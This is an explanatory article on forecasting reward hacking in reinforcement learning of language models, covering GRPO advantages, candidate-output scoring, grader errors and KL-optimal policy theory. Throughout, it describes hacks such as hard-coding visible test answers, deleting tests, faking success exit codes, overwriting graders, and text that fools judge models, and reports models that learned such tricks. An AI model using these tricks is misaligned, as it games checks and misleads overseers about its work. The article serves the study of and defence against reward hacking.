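# Predicting what reinforcement learning will teach a model by scoring candidate outputs

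## Reinforcement learning and the problem of predicting what a reward teaches

Reinforcement learning trains a system by scoring what it does and adjusting it to make high-scoring behaviour more common. Companies that build large language models use it as one of the last stages of training, once a model can already continue text and answer questions. Developers choose the scoring rule, so they control the resulting behaviour only indirectly. A rule intended to favour working software may also favour software that does nothing except pass a few tests. One way to look for such problems in advance is to score a range of outputs that the model might produce, from good solutions to tricks that merely score well, and treat the ranking as a forecast of what training will teach.

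### Policies, rewards and advantages

Given a prompt, a language model assigns a probability to every possible next token (a word or piece of a word), samples one, and repeats. It will usually produce different texts if given the same prompt twice. The model therefore defines a probability distribution over outputs for each prompt, which researchers call a policy. The starting policy is the policy before reinforcement learning begins.

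In games and robotics, a policy makes many moves in a row, and each move changes the situation that follows. Training a language model is usually simpler. Lambert's (2026) textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* treats one prompt and one completed output as a whole episode, usually with a single reward for the entire output. The reward is a number that may come from a program that checks a mathematical answer, a suite of software tests, or a second model trained to imitate human preferences.

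Many current recipes use group relative policy optimization (GRPO), which DeepSeek introduced, or a close variant. At each step, the policy produces several outputs for the same prompt, and the grader gives each one a reward. For rewards r₁ to r_G, the advantage of output i is its reward minus the group's average, rᵢ − (r₁ + … + r_G)/G. The trainer then adjusts the model's parameters to make outputs with a positive advantage more likely and those with a negative advantage less likely.

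A coding task shows the arithmetic. Deng, Bie and Ponomareva (2026), in *SimHack*, trained small models on programming problems from the practice site LeetCode. In one of their set-ups the prompt displays a few example tests. Code earns 0.5 points if it compiles and 3 more if it passes either the full hidden test suite or merely the examples on display. One of the problems is to count the ways of colouring an m-by-n grid with three colours so that no two neighbouring cells match. Suppose that the policy produces these four outputs for it:

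| Output | Reward | Advantage |
|---|---|---|
| Program that counts the colourings correctly | 3.5 | +1.625 |
| Program that returns memorised answers for the examples and 0 for everything else | 3.5 | +1.625 |
| Program that runs but gives wrong answers | 0.5 | −1.375 |
| Text that does not compile | 0 | −1.875 |

The average reward is 1.875. The update makes the first two kinds of output more likely and the last two less likely, with a cap on how far one update should shift the probabilities. The updated policy then generates the next group. Real runs do this for many prompts at once. *MiMo-V2.6* (2026), from the Chinese company Xiaomi, describes steps of 1,568 prompts with 16 outputs each, or about 25,000 outputs in total.

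An output's advantage depends on the rewards of the other outputs in its group. If the other three outputs had all failed to compile, the program with wrong answers would have had an advantage of +0.375, and training would have made the model more likely to produce it. If all four outputs earn the same reward, every advantage is zero and the model learns nothing from the group. Xiaomi's trainer filters out groups in which every output passes or every output fails.

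GRPO in its original form also divides each advantage by the standard deviation of the group's rewards. This matters most when nearly all the outputs in a group receive the same reward. In a group of sixteen outputs, with a reward of 1 for success and 0 for failure, the division raises the advantage of a lone success from 0.94 to 3.9. If half the outputs succeed, it raises each success's advantage from 0.5 to 1. *The Art of Scaling Reinforcement Learning Compute for LLMs* (Khatri, Madaan and colleagues, 2025) compared dividing by the group's standard deviation, dividing by the whole batch's, and not dividing at all, and found similar performance. It measured performance by the pass rate on mathematics problems, which does not show whether the choice is equally harmless when the lone success is a rare trick.

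Many recipes add a KL penalty, which penalizes the policy for moving away from the starting policy. The penalty is based on the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a measure of how far one probability distribution is from another, and a coefficient, β, sets its strength. A larger β keeps the policy closer to the starting policy. A kind of output that the starting policy almost never produces can become common only if its extra reward outweighs the penalty. Deng and colleagues set β to 0.001 by default. According to Lambert, many recipes for reasoning models have dropped the penalty, and Khatri and colleagues also left it out of their base recipe. Predictions that depend on the penalty therefore fit some current runs better than others.

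### Reward hacking

The second program in the table is a case of reward hacking, because it earns high reward without doing what the reward was meant to measure. A model wrote it during the *SimHack* runs. It returns 3 for a 1-by-1 grid, 6 for a 1-by-2 grid, 580986 for a 5-by-5 grid and 0 for every other size, including a 2-by-2 grid, where the right answer is 18.

This program and the correct one both earn 3.5, so they have the same advantage, and training strengthens both without distinguishing between them. *Coding or Cheating?* (2026), a study of coding agents, makes the general point that training strengthens any behaviour that collects the reward exactly as it would strengthen an honest solution, even when the behaviour defeats the purpose of the task. The other known tricks it lists for software tasks include editing or deleting the tests, and exiting early with a status code that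 signals success.

Learned rewards have a milder form of the same fault. Reward models give high scores to long answers with headers and lists, and policies learn to write that way even when it doesn't improve their answers, as Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) note in *Forecasting How RLHF Responds to Reward-Model Edits Before Training*.

A useful forecast is about strategies, meaning classes of outputs that approach the task in the same way, because a long text almost never recurs word for word. Counting the colourings is one strategy, regardless of variable names, and memorising the examples is another. Someone has to define these classes. In the set-up with visible examples, Deng and colleagues label an output a hack only if it passes every visible example and none of the additional hidden tests. They put a half-right algorithm that happens to fit the examples in a residual class, along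 with syntax errors. A looser definition would have produced a higher hacking rate from the same outputs, so a forecast and the run that tests it must use the same definition.

### Why a forecast is worth having

The simplest way to learn what a reward teaches is to train a model on it and examine the result, but this is expensive at full scale. Xiaomi spent $2.6 million on reinforcement learning for the larger of its two MiMo-V2.6 models and $0.9 million for the smaller. The longest run in the study by Khatri and colleagues took 100,000 GPU-hours. Lambert estimates that developing a training recipe can easily take 10 to 100 times as much computing power as the last few runs.

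Experiments on small models take far less compute. Deng and colleagues' runs on a four-billion-parameter model averaged about 49 GPU-hours. But each new reward requires a new run, and Wang and colleagues, who put a run at hundreds of GPU-hours, write that teams evaluate most edits to a reward model on short runs or not at all. In *PoEM*, Hamidieh, Daras and Torralba (2026) ask whether one can predict the policy that reinforcement learning would produce under a new reward without training on that reward. Their method does this by combining models already trained on other rewards.

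One run also does not reliably predict the next. A training recipe consists of the starting policy, the prompts and their order, and settings such as the learning rate and the number of outputs per prompt. Two runs of the same recipe can still differ in their seed, the number that starts the computer's random draws. A different seed produces different outputs in the first groups, which lead to different updates, and the runs diverge. Deng and colleagues trained ten runs for each of eight recipes, repeatedly split each set of ten in half, and compared the median step at which hacking took over in each half. The two medians differed by about 24% on average, so five full training runs gave only a rough estimate of when hacking would take over in five more runs of the same recipe.

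Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) describes several cases in which the company, which makes the Claude models, discovered reward hacking late. In February 2026 it discarded three days of training on its Mythos Preview model. The model had begun writing notes to "the reviewer" in its code, even on tasks that mentioned no reviewer, and was adding many caveats to its answers to collect a reward meant to encourage honesty. Anthropic did not detect the earlier Claude Sonnet 3.7's tendency to hack rewards until late in training. In April 2026 the company froze changes to its training environments (the tasks together with their graders) for about a month, and it flagged more than 10% of them for faults ranging from reward hacking to broken tasks.

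Rolling back training takes time, but leaving the hack in place may be worse. When Anthropic deliberately trained a model on 80 environments that its staff knew were hackable, the model became willing to take potentially harmful actions in simulations to complete its tasks. Developers also cannot always fix the reward during training, because adding a hack detector to it may teach the policy to disguise the hack, as Deng and colleagues point out.

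Scoring candidate outputs may give some warning of what a reward will teach, and it requires only sampling and grading. The candidate set, which is the set of outputs a team scores, may come from the policy itself or from people who write examples of the tricks they fear. Before the first training run, for instance, Wang and colleagues sampled 16 responses to each of 200 prompts from every policy they planned to train further, and scored them under the old and the edited reward models.

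### Three claims a forecast can make

The most natural way to read a ranking is as a prediction that the top strategy will come to make up most of the policy's outputs. The ranking in the grid example doesn't support such a prediction, because correct counting and memorising tie at 3.5. Even where the scores differ, a prediction is hard to check and easy to misuse unless it specifies a point in training. Wang and colleagues used their samples to rank edits by how much each would widen the gap between the reward in training and the judgement of stronger models. Over the first 30 steps, the predicted order closely matched the observed one, with a rank correlation of 0.94, where 1 means identical order. By step 200, the order had reversed for the edits that the researchers had built for the experiment, although it held for real upgrades of the reward model.

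Other forecasts concern timing. Deng and colleagues define the onset of hacking as the first training step at which at least half of the sampled outputs hack. Even if a team expected hacking to dominate eventually, it could use a good estimate of onset to stop the run early or change the order of the prompts. However, scores alone do not show when onset will occur. In the *SimHack* runs, policies that hacked more often before training sometimes took longer to reach onset, and changing the learning rate or the number of outputs per prompt also shifted it. *Systematic Reward Hacking and Prime Sprints* (2026), from the AI company Prime Intellect, similarly argues that loosely specified rewards only partly explain hacking, and that training dynamics also contribute. Since changing the random seed alone shifts onset, a forecast of timing should give a range of steps rather than a single step.

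For safety, the most valuable claim is that the model will not learn a particular bad strategy. A low score is evidence for this, because training makes an output less likely whenever it appears and scores below its group's average. Absence from the candidate set is much weaker evidence. Suppose a trick appears in one in a million of the starting policy's samples. A candidate set of 3,200 outputs, the number that Wang and colleagues drew from each policy, would have about a 0.3% chance of containing it. A run that samples 25,000 outputs per step, as Xiaomi's does, would produce it about once every 40 steps, even if training had not made it more common. If it then scored above its group's average, the update would make it more likely.

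## How candidate outputs are generated, scored and read as a forecast

To make a forecast, a team lists the strategies it can think of and obtains several outputs for each. It checks that each output uses the intended strategy, scores the outputs with the reward it plans to train on, and compares the average and spread of each strategy's scores. Then it writes down what it expects training to do.

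OpenAI's *Graders*, a guide for customers of a fine-tuning service that the company is winding down, describes much of this procedure as a way to debug a grader. It tells developers to collect answers from models and human experts, decide what grade each answer deserves, and confirm that the grader ranks the answers in that order. If the grader is itself a language model, they should also run several answers through it to check whether its grades are stable. Forecasting requires a further inference, from the grades of some fixed outputs to how a policy will change over hundreds of updates. Developers make the same inference when they choose a reward model by its score on a benchmark of better and worse answers.

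### A coding task with four strategies

Suppose a team plans to train a model on programming problems. Each prompt shows the tests, and the reward is the share of tests that the program passes. The team samples the starting policy many times and sorts the outputs by strategy into four groups. A strategy's starting frequency is its share of these samples.

| Strategy | Starting frequency | Average reward | Advantage |
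|---|---|---|---|
| Full solution | 0.20 | 0.95 | +0.45 |
| Partial solution | 0.60 | 0.50 | 0 |
| Hard-coded test answers | 0.01 | 1.00 | +0.50 |
| Empty answer | 0.19 | 0 | −0.50 |

Full solutions have an average reward of 0.95 because one in twenty exceeds the time limit and receives 0. The policy's average reward is 0.20 × 0.95 + 0.60 × 0.50 + 0.01 × 1.00 + 0.19 × 0 = 0.50. The last column shows each strategy's reward minus this average.

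Hard-coding has the highest reward, so ranking the outputs by reward alone, without considering their starting frequencies, leads to the forecast that the trained model will hard-code the test answers. But the starting policy writes full solutions twenty times as often as it hard-codes, and they earn only 0.05 less, so it is far from clear that hard-coding would overtake them in a run of ordinary length. The table more strongly supports the forecast that empty answers will become rarer, because they are common enough to appear in most groups and nearly always score below the group's average.

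### Obtaining the outputs

Sampling the starting policy yields the kind of outputs it will produce in the first steps of training, and is the only way to measure starting frequencies. But sampling can miss rare strategies. Sixteen samples from the policy in the example have an 85% chance of containing no hard-coded program, and the team would need about 300 samples for a 95% chance of seeing one. Sampling also misses anything the policy can do only after some training.

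These gaps do not always matter. *When the Reward Suite Is Leaky* (2026) studied short Python problems whose original tests accept some wrong programs. It estimated how leaky each problem's tests were from sixteen samples per problem, taken from the model before training. These estimates had a rank correlation of 0.80 with the amount of reward that training later gave to apparently wrong programs. Sampling worked well here because training mostly selected among existing errors. The model was already producing the same wrong outputs before training, and the rate at which they were rewarded did not grow during the run.

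Another option is to ask a capable model for outputs that score well without doing the task. *Scalable Weak-to-Strong Verifier Hardening for Agent Environments* (Zeng, Zhong and colleagues, 2026) did this on 1,860 command-line tasks. Three leading models, without access to the graders' code, produced 3,632 successful hacks across 409 of the tasks, or 22%. Such a search shows that a reward can be hacked. It is much weaker evidence about whether a particular policy will learn to hack it, because the prompted model has its own skills and habits, and ordinary training doesn't include a request to cheat. *Countdown-Code* (2026) raises the concern that demonstrations which prompt a model to hack, or fine-tune it on hacks, may not reflect how the behaviour arises in real training.

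People can also write the outputs themselves, or edit good ones to make them bad. This gives precise control over what each output contains, but it covers only faults that somebody has thought of. *Gaia2* (2026), which presents a benchmark for assistants that operate simulated phone apps, tested its grader on reference solutions that had been altered in ways known to keep them valid or make them invalid. It notes that such tests "only catch anticipated behaviors" and may not resemble what agents really do. It therefore also compared the grader's verdicts with hand labels for 450 real agent runs, and they agreed 98% of the time.

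When the same team trained an agent against an early version of the grader, it learned a different behavior on search tasks, where it only had to send the user an answer. It filled the message with increasingly complicated template code. The code contained no useful information, but it overwhelmed the language model judging the message, and that model passed it. A person writing outputs by hand would be unlikely to produce this one, as would an agent that had never trained against the grader.

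A search for exploits can find such outputs by trying candidates against the grader, keeping those that score well, and varying them. *Adversarial Reward Auditing for Active Detection and Mitigation of Reward Hacking* (2026) trains a separate "Hacker" policy against a frozen reward model, which uses some of the compute that a forecast is supposed to save. The result depends on how much effort goes into the search. In an audit by Rajan, summarised in Gupta and Joshi's survey of faulty graders, *Checking the Checkers* (2026), an attacker found a wrong patch that passed the tests on 18.4% of sampled software tasks with a single attempt, and on 28.5% with repeated attempts. The result also depends on which model searches. Zeng and colleagues had a weaker model find and repair flaws in a set of graders, and a stronger model that could read the repaired code still cheated successfully in 63% of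 its attempts.

Candidates found by search can also exaggerate the danger for a policy that never writes them. Gupta and Joshi describe a search for short strings that make a judge model approve wrong answers. The best strings succeeded more than 90% of the time for 22 of 24 pairings of judge and dataset, but more realistic strings succeeded at most 58% of the time.

It is sensible to draw candidates from several sources and record where each output came from. Only the outputs sampled from the model can be used to measure how often it produces a behavior before training. If the team wrote a trick or found it by search, its starting frequency is unknown until someone estimates it separately.

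### Checking labels and comparing scores

Small labelling errors can badly distort the forecast for rare strategies. Suppose that the team in the coding example mislabels one partial solution in a hundred as hard-coded. Because partial solutions are so common, these mistakes make up 0.6% of all outputs, while real hard-coding makes up 1%. The average reward of the class labelled "hard-coded" falls from 1.00 to 0.81, and the full solution becomes the forecast winner. Automatic labels therefore need checking. In *When the Reward Suite Is Leaky*, stricter tests flagged programs as having earned undeserved reward, but an audit of one model family found that only about half of the flagged programs were actually wrong. Zeng and colleagues used a language model to decide which high-scoring runs were hacks, and had people audit its decisions.

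The scores should come from the exact reward that training will use, including any length penalty, time limit or cut-off. Graders that involve a language model or unreliable tests can give the same output different scores, so each output should be scored several times. Gupta and Joshi distinguish random errors, which occur regardless of what a right or wrong answer looks like, from systematic ones, which depend on some property of the output, such as its format or a keyword. A policy can learn to trigger a systematic error but not a random one. Averaging repeated scores removes much of the random noise but keeps the systematic errors, which the forecast should include because training will reward them too.

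Scoring each output repeatedly does not reduce the variation among outputs of the same strategy. In the example, the standard error of the average over 20 full solutions is about 0.05, as large as the gap between full solutions and hard-coding. With 100 full solutions it falls to about 0.02, and the order of the two strategies becomes reasonably clear. A wide spread may also mean that the team has defined a strategy too broadly. If a judge gives full marks to one kind of nearly empty answer and zero to the rest, nearly empty answers have a low average score, but training can still reinforce the kind that gets full marks, so the team should treat that kind as a separate strategy.

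Scores should be compared only between outputs for the same prompt, because advantages are also calculated within a prompt. If a policy hard-codes mainly on difficult problems, where its honest attempts usually fail, the pooled averages of 1.00 and 0.95 would greatly understate the gap on those problems.

The last step is to state the forecast so that a training run could prove it wrong. For example, a team could write "With this reward and recipe, at least half of the sampled programs will hard-code test answers by step 500" rather than "Hard-coding is a risk." The team also has to write down what counts as hard-coding, and the step number has to come from other runs or from theory.

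### What the ranking assumes

A ranking forecasts the outcome of training only if several conditions hold. The hardest to meet is that the candidate set covers whatever training can find, because training samples far more outputs than a team can score in advance, from a policy that keeps changing. The template code in *Gaia2* violated this condition.

The candidate outputs must also be representative examples of their strategies. A clumsy example of a trick may fail where a polished version would pass, and a single label can cover several mechanisms. For one task that Zeng and colleagues audited, models cheated independently with fake packages, fake processes and fake program files. A low score for one of these is weak evidence about how the other two would score.

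A forecaster also assumes that the grader will behave in training as it did on the candidates. Even if the grader's code stays the same, its error rate depends on the outputs it grades. Almost all the error rates Gupta and Joshi collected come from fixed sets of outputs. In one study they cite, which involved no reinforcement learning, the share of wrong answers that a judge model caught fell from 68% to 17% as the answering model became stronger. *OPD Before RL* (2026) reports a similar problem during training. Answers increasingly included claims that they satisfied the grading rubric, even when a requested derivation was missing, and the judge could reward those claims. By step 600, all eight answers received full rubric credit in 41% of prompt groups, so the rubric could no longer rank the answers in those groups. Gupta and Joshi recommend measuring a grader's errors on the policy's own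 outputs at both the start and the end of training, but a forecaster can make only the first measurement.

The forecast assumes that each strategy's reward stays the same as the model improves. In the coding example, partial solutions that now pass half of the tests may later pass 80%. Tricks can improve too. Gupta and Joshi describe experiments by Wu and Tang in which policies could overwrite the program that graded them. Early attempts failed and the policies moved away from tampering, but later attempts succeeded, most readily when honest work earned little reward. Scores from the early attempts would have ranked tampering near the bottom.

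Even if all of this holds, ranking outputs by reward alone assumes that training will teach the highest-scoring one. OpenAI's *Reinforcement fine-tuning* warns customers that a model with a 0% success rate on a task cannot improve through this kind of training, because there is no success to reinforce. Training likewise cannot reinforce a hack that the policy never samples, however high it would score. The ranking also cannot account for the shifts in onset that Deng and colleagues produced by changing the training recipe, because those changes do not alter the rewards of a given set of outputs.

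### Earlier tests of reward functions

Researchers were scoring chosen behaviours to examine a reward well before they trained language models with reinforcement learning. Andrew Ng, a computer scientist who worked on autonomous helicopters at Stanford, taught a version of the idea as a way to diagnose failed training. His lecture slides, *Advice for applying Machine Learning*, describe a controller that was trained in a simulator but flies much worse than a human pilot. If it flies well in the simulator but not in reality, the problem is in the simulator. Otherwise, the engineer scores both the pilot and the controller with the cost function used in training. If the pilot has the lower cost, the cost function correctly favours the better flying, and the learning algorithm failed to minimise it. If the pilot's cost is equal or higher, the cost function is wrong.

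In *Machine Learning Yearning*, Ng (2022) applies the test to a reward for landing a helicopter with its engine off, and points out that the human's trajectory (the sequence of states and actions) doesn't have to be optimal, only better than the learner's. Ng's test needs a trained policy to supply the bad trajectory, but a team that can guess that trajectory can make the comparison before training. In the coding example, a full solution averages 0.95 and a hard-coded program gets 1.00, so the team needs to fix the reward whichever learning algorithm it uses.

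Gleave, Dennis and colleagues (2020), in *Quantifying Differences in Reward Functions*, used the same distinction to criticise the usual way of judging a reward, which was to train a policy on it and watch what the policy did. A good reward can look bad because the algorithm failed to optimise it (a false negative). A bad reward can also look good. Suppose a user prefers outcome A to B and B to C, but the reward ranks A first, C second and B last. The trained policy goes to A, and nothing seems wrong until A becomes unavailable and the policy goes to C, the worst outcome for the user.

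The Equivalent-Policy Invariant Comparison (EPIC) distance compares two reward functions without training anything. Each function assigns a reward to a transition, which consists of a state, an action and the next state. EPIC first removes differences due to potential shaping, a type of bonus that changes individual rewards but not which policy is best. It then scores a sample of transitions under both functions and calculates the correlation ρ between the two sets of scores. The distance is √((1 − ρ)/2), which is 0 for equivalent rewards and 1 for exactly opposed ones.

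Gleave and colleagues proved that if the distance between two rewards is D, an optimal policy for one loses at most 16K‖R‖₂D/(1 − γ) when evaluated with the other. Here ‖R‖₂ measures the size of the reward used for evaluation, and γ is the discount on later rewards. K must be large enough that no transition is more than K times as likely under the optimal policies as in the distribution from which transitions are sampled. If an optimal policy makes a transition that this distribution excludes, no finite K exists and the guarantee does not apply.

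This is the coverage assumption in mathematical form. Scoring a sample puts a bound on the outcome of training only if the sample could have included what the fully trained policy does. Sampling all transitions uniformly satisfies the condition in a finite world, but K can then be as large as the number of states squared times the number of actions. If the states are texts, the bound is too loose to rule out any outcome in practice. EPIC also needs a true reward for comparison, which Gleave and colleagues concede is rarely available outside benchmarks.

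Knox, Allievi and colleagues (2021), in *Reward (Mis)design for Autonomous Driving*, relied instead on judgements that almost everyone shares. They reviewed 19 publications on reinforcement learning for driving and examined ten of them closely. One check compared the total reward for a car that drives well until it crashes halfway to its destination with the total for a car that stays parked. They could calculate this for nine of the ten reward functions, and seven of those gave the crash the higher total. Those seven reward functions are faulty, but training on them won't necessarily produce a car that crashes, because a completed trip may score higher than both.

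Knox and colleagues then added the completed trip and calculated how often a car could crash before driving scored no better than staying parked. None of the nine published rewards they examined required safer driving than their rough estimate for a drunk American driver aged 16 or 17, although one of the nine was for a racing game. *Towards Improving Reward Design in RL* (Muslimani, Johnstonbaugh and colleagues, 2025) gives a similar example with simple numbers, in which a successful trip scores 10, staying parked scores 0 and a crash scores −50. If trips succeed with probability p, driving and parking score the same when 10p − 50(1 − p) = 0, or p = 5/6. This reward ranks the three outcomes correctly, yet it favours driving over parking as long as fewer than one trip in six ends in a crash. A policy produces a mixture of outcomes, so a reward that ranks single outputs correctly may still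 favour an unacceptable mixture.

Another of their checks starts from bad behaviour in a trained policy. The designer edits the trajectory as little as possible to remove the behaviour, then scores both versions. If the original scores higher, the reward probably has a loophole. Hand-written candidates can be paired in the same way, because when two programs differ only in whether they use a trick, little else can explain a difference in their scores.

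Muslimani and colleagues summarized such comparisons in a single number, the trajectory alignment coefficient. A person states preferences between pairs of trajectories, and the total reward of each trajectory implies preferences over the same pairs. If the two sets of preferences agree on P pairs and disagree on Q, the coefficient is (P − Q)/√((P + Q + X)(P + Q + Y)), where X counts the pairs tied only under the reward and Y counts those tied only in the person's view. It ranges from −1 to 1. In a study, 11 reinforcement learning practitioners had a 41% higher success rate at choosing rewards that trained good policies when they had access to the coefficient.

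The coefficient measures agreement across the whole ranking, so a reward can rank the best strategy first and still score low. Suppose a person ranks the coding strategies, from best to worst, as full solution, partial solution, hard-coding and empty answer. The example's reward orders four of the six pairs the same way and scores 0.33. A reward that put full solutions first but reversed the other three would match on only three pairs and score 0. The score also depends on which trajectories are compared. *Reward Learning through Ranking Mean Squared Error* (2026) uses trajectories from training itself, so they are realistic, but the result isn't available before training.

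*Reward Model Evaluation via Automatically-Ranked Policy Alignment* (Aoran Wang, Lei Ou and colleagues, AAAI 2026) argues that pairwise preferences are too coarse to separate very good rewards from moderately good ones. Its method builds a ranked series of policies, starting with one that imitates the rejected trajectories in a set of human comparisons and moving towards expert behaviour in steps that, under the method's assumptions, each improve the policy. It then samples trajectories from every policy, scores them with the candidate reward, and computes the rank correlation between these scores and the known order of the policies.

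A ladder from bad to expert behaviour tests whether reward rises as behaviour improves, but it leaves out behaviour that earns more reward than the expert's without being any better. In the coding example, a ladder of empty answers, partial solutions and full solutions would have average rewards of 0, 0.50 and 0.95. The rank correlation would be 1, but the test would not include hard-coding, which earns 1.00.

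## Theory: where training ends if it fully optimises the reward

If training maximises reward minus a KL penalty, and continues until no change to the policy can improve this objective, a short formula gives the final policy from just the starting policy, the rewards and the penalty coefficient β. In the coding example with four strategies, any of three strategies can end up the most likely, depending on β.

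### The policy that maximises reward minus the penalty

Take a single prompt. Let π₀(y) be the starting policy's probability of output y, π(y) the trained policy's probability of it, and r(y) its reward. All logarithms here are natural. The trainer maximises

Σ π(y) r(y) − β Σ π(y) log(π(y)/π₀(y)),

where both sums run over every possible output. The first sum is the average reward, and the second is the KL divergence from the starting policy. Because r(y) equals β log exp(r(y)/β), the two sums combine into

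−β Σ π(y) log[π(y) / (π₀(y) exp(r(y)/β))].

The terms π₀(y) exp(r(y)/β) do not add up to 1. Dividing each by their total, Z, gives a proper probability distribution:

π*(y) = π₀(y) exp(r(y)/β) / Z.

The objective is then β log Z − β KL(π‖π*), and only the second term depends on π. A KL divergence is zero when two distributions are identical and positive otherwise, so π* is the single best policy. *Exponential families from a single KL identity* (2026) derives the result from this kind of identity. It notes that physicists call this form the Boltzmann distribution, and that research on fine-tuning language models largely rediscovered it.

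Training therefore multiplies each output's starting probability by exp(r(y)/β), then rescales the results to sum to one. If output A earns β more reward than output B, the odds of A against B rise by a factor of e, about 2.7. An output with a starting probability of zero stays at zero, but this excludes very little in principle, because a language model gives almost any text some tiny probability. As β approaches zero, the policy concentrates on the highest-reward outputs that the starting policy can produce (*From Approximation to Emergence*, 2026).

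π* depends on the ratio of the rewards to β, so doubling every reward has the same effect as halving β. With the β of 0.001 and the 3-point bonus that Deng and colleagues used, the bonus multiplies a passing program's weight by e³⁰⁰⁰, so the formula predicts that failing programs will almost disappear. The two grid-colouring programs that tied at 3.5 keep their starting probability ratio for every β.

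### From outputs to strategies

A strategy's final share is the sum of π*(y) over its outputs. This equals the strategy's starting frequency times the average of exp(r(y)/β) over the starting policy's outputs that use the strategy, divided by Z.

The sum is simplest when all outputs of a strategy have the same reward. Suppose this is true in the coding example, and that full solutions average 0.95 only because a busy grading server delays one run in twenty past the time limit, regardless of which program it is running. Every full solution then has an expected reward of 0.95, and the formula gives these shares:

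| Strategy | Starting policy | β = 0.5 | β = 0.1 | β = 0.01 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full solution | 20% | 41% | 90% | 12% |
| Partial solution | 60% | 50% | 3% | under 0.1% |
| Hard-coded test answers | 1% | 2% | 7% | 88% |
| Empty answer | 19% | 6% | under 0.1% | under 0.1% |

The scores are the same in every column. With a strong penalty, partial solutions remain the most common because they started out so common. With a weaker one, full solutions are the most common, and with a very weak one the policy mostly hard-codes. If strategy A has a higher reward but a lower starting frequency than strategy B, A becomes more common than B when the penalty coefficient β falls below (r_A − r_B)/log(p_B/p_A), where r is the reward and p is the starting frequency. Full solutions overtake partial ones at β = 0.41, and hard-coding overtakes full solutions at about 0.017.

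This threshold depends on starting frequencies only through a logarithm. If the policy hard-coded once in a million samples instead of once in a hundred, the second threshold would fall from 0.017 to 0.004. Errors in the rewards are more serious, and their effect grows as β shrinks. An error of 0.02, about the standard error from 100 sampled full solutions, changes the odds by a factor of 1.2 at β = 0.1 and by a factor of 7.4 at β = 0.01.

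Now suppose that the server works properly, but one full solution in twenty is a slow program that always scores 0, while the other nineteen always score 1.00. Full solutions still average 0.95, but training can now drop the slow programs, and the remaining ones score the same as hard-coding. At β = 0.01 the formula gives 95% full solutions and 5% hard-coding, and lowering β further does not change this. The forecast for a very weak penalty has reversed, although every average in the team's table is still the same. Grading the same programs several times would show which case applies.

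For a given average reward, variation among a strategy's outputs always increases its share, because the exponential raises the weight of the best outputs by more than it lowers the weight of the worst. If the rewards within a strategy follow a normal distribution with variance v, the strategy does as well as one whose outputs all earn the average plus v/(2β). For example, if half of the partial solutions earned 0.2 and half earned 0.8, their average would still be 0.50, but their share at β = 0.1 would be 24% instead of 3%. When β is small, a forecast therefore depends mostly on each strategy's best outputs, which a small sample is likely to miss.

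It is also unclear how closely a good optimiser has to approach π*. In the busy-server example with β = 0.01, the formula gives hard-coding a probability of 88%. The maximum of reward minus penalty is 0.955, and a policy that wrote only full solutions would reach 0.934. Training could therefore get within about 2% of the maximum while favouring full solutions over the hard-coding that the formula predicts. *Asymptotics of Language Model Alignment* (Yang, Salamatian and colleagues, 2024) proves that if a policy stays within the optimum's KL distance of the start and comes within ε of its average reward, it can differ from the optimum by a KL divergence of at most ε/β. This limit is loose when β is small, which is also when the formula predicts the largest shifts from the starting model.

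### Best-of-N as a cheap substitute

Nobody can compute Z for a real model, since the sum runs over all possible texts. A team can approximate π* by sampling N outputs from the starting policy and picking one at random with probability proportional to exp(r(y)/β). *Soft Best-of-n Sampling for Model Alignment* (2025) proves that the KL divergence between π* and the distribution of the chosen output is at most log(1 + C²/N), where C is the standard deviation of exp(r(y)/β) divided by its mean. In the coding example with the busy server, C² is 3.6 at β = 0.1 and 77 at β = 0.01, so the weaker penalty requires about twenty times as many samples for the same guarantee. When one rare strategy dominates π*, C² is roughly 1 divided by that strategy's frequency under the starting policy.

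Using too few samples understates how much training would change the policy. Phan, Mackey and Alvarez-Melis (2026), in *Universal Bounds for Self-Normalized Kullback-Leibler Estimation*, proved that the distribution produced by this kind of sampling is never further from the starting policy, in KL divergence, than π* is. They also worked out exact results for a model with only eight possible outputs. The optimum was close to the starting policy when the reward favoured outputs that were already common, and much further away when the reward favoured rare ones.

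Ordinary best-of-N doesn't use β. It samples N outputs and keeps the one with the highest reward. In the example, if repeated grading has averaged out the server's delays, a hard-coded program wins whenever the sample contains one, which has probability 1 − 0.99ᴺ. The most likely winner is a partial solution up to N = 3, a full solution from N = 4 to 68, and a hard-coded program from N = 69. Raising N therefore changes the most likely kind of output in the same order as lowering β.

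The two methods still weigh the strategies differently. *BoNBoN Alignment for Large Language Models and the Sweetness of Best-of-n Sampling* (Gui, Gârbacea and Veitch, 2024) shows that both reweight the same starting policy, but best-of-N uses only the rank of each reward. So hard-coding would overtake full solutions at N = 69 even if it scored only a millionth of a point higher. Best-of-16 and the optimum at β = 0.08 are about equally far from the starting policy, yet hard-coding makes up 15% of outputs under best-of-16 and 8% under the optimum. When a trick scores only slightly higher than honest work, best-of-N can overestimate how much of the trick a KL-penalised run would learn.

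Researchers usually use log N − (N−1)/N to measure how far best-of-N moves from the starting policy. *Theoretical Guarantees on the Best-of-n Alignment Policy* (Beirami, Agarwal and colleagues, 2024) proved that this is only an upper bound on the KL divergence, although many papers treated it as the exact value. Its simplest counterexample is a model with two equally likely outputs, where the true divergence can never exceed log 2, about 0.69, but the bound grows without limit as N increases. The bound is close when rewards do not tie and N is small enough that the same output is unlikely to turn up twice. Test suites produce many ties, and in the coding example at N = 69 the bound is 3.2 and the true value is 2.4.

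How close best-of-N comes to the optimum depends on the measure. Gui and colleagues used the win rate, the chance that the chosen output scores at least as well as a fresh sample from the starting policy. When no rewards tie, best-of-N has a win rate of N/(N+1), less than one percentage point below the highest possible at the same KL divergence. But the win rate doesn't reflect the size of reward differences, which affects the result of a KL-penalised run.

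For average reward, the proofs need stronger assumptions. Yang and colleagues showed that best-of-N and the KL-constrained optimum become equivalent as outputs grow longer, if the model picks each token independently, the reward is a sum over tokens, and N grows exponentially with the length. *The Asymptotics of Language Model Alignment with Memory* (Balasundaram and Rameshwar, 2026) extended this to models whose next token depends on a limited stretch of the preceding text, and showed that the divergence per token goes to zero. The reward must still break down into local pieces, so neither result covers a test suite that passes or fails a whole program. Balasundaram and Rameshwar also found that for single-step outputs the match is exact only if rewards follow one particular distribution, which rises exponentially up to a maximum.

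Best-of-N can also miss rare hacks, because it can only choose an output that it has drawn and so raises an output's probability by at most a factor of N. A trick with a starting frequency of one in a million appears in at most 0.1% of best-of-1,000 results. The optimum has no such limit. If the trick earns a reward of 1.00, full solutions earn 0.95, and β is 0.001, the trick's odds against full solutions rise by a factor of e⁵⁰, or about 5 × 10²¹, so the formula predicts that virtually every output will use the trick. Its absence from best-of-N results is therefore weak evidence that a long run with a weak penalty would avoid it.

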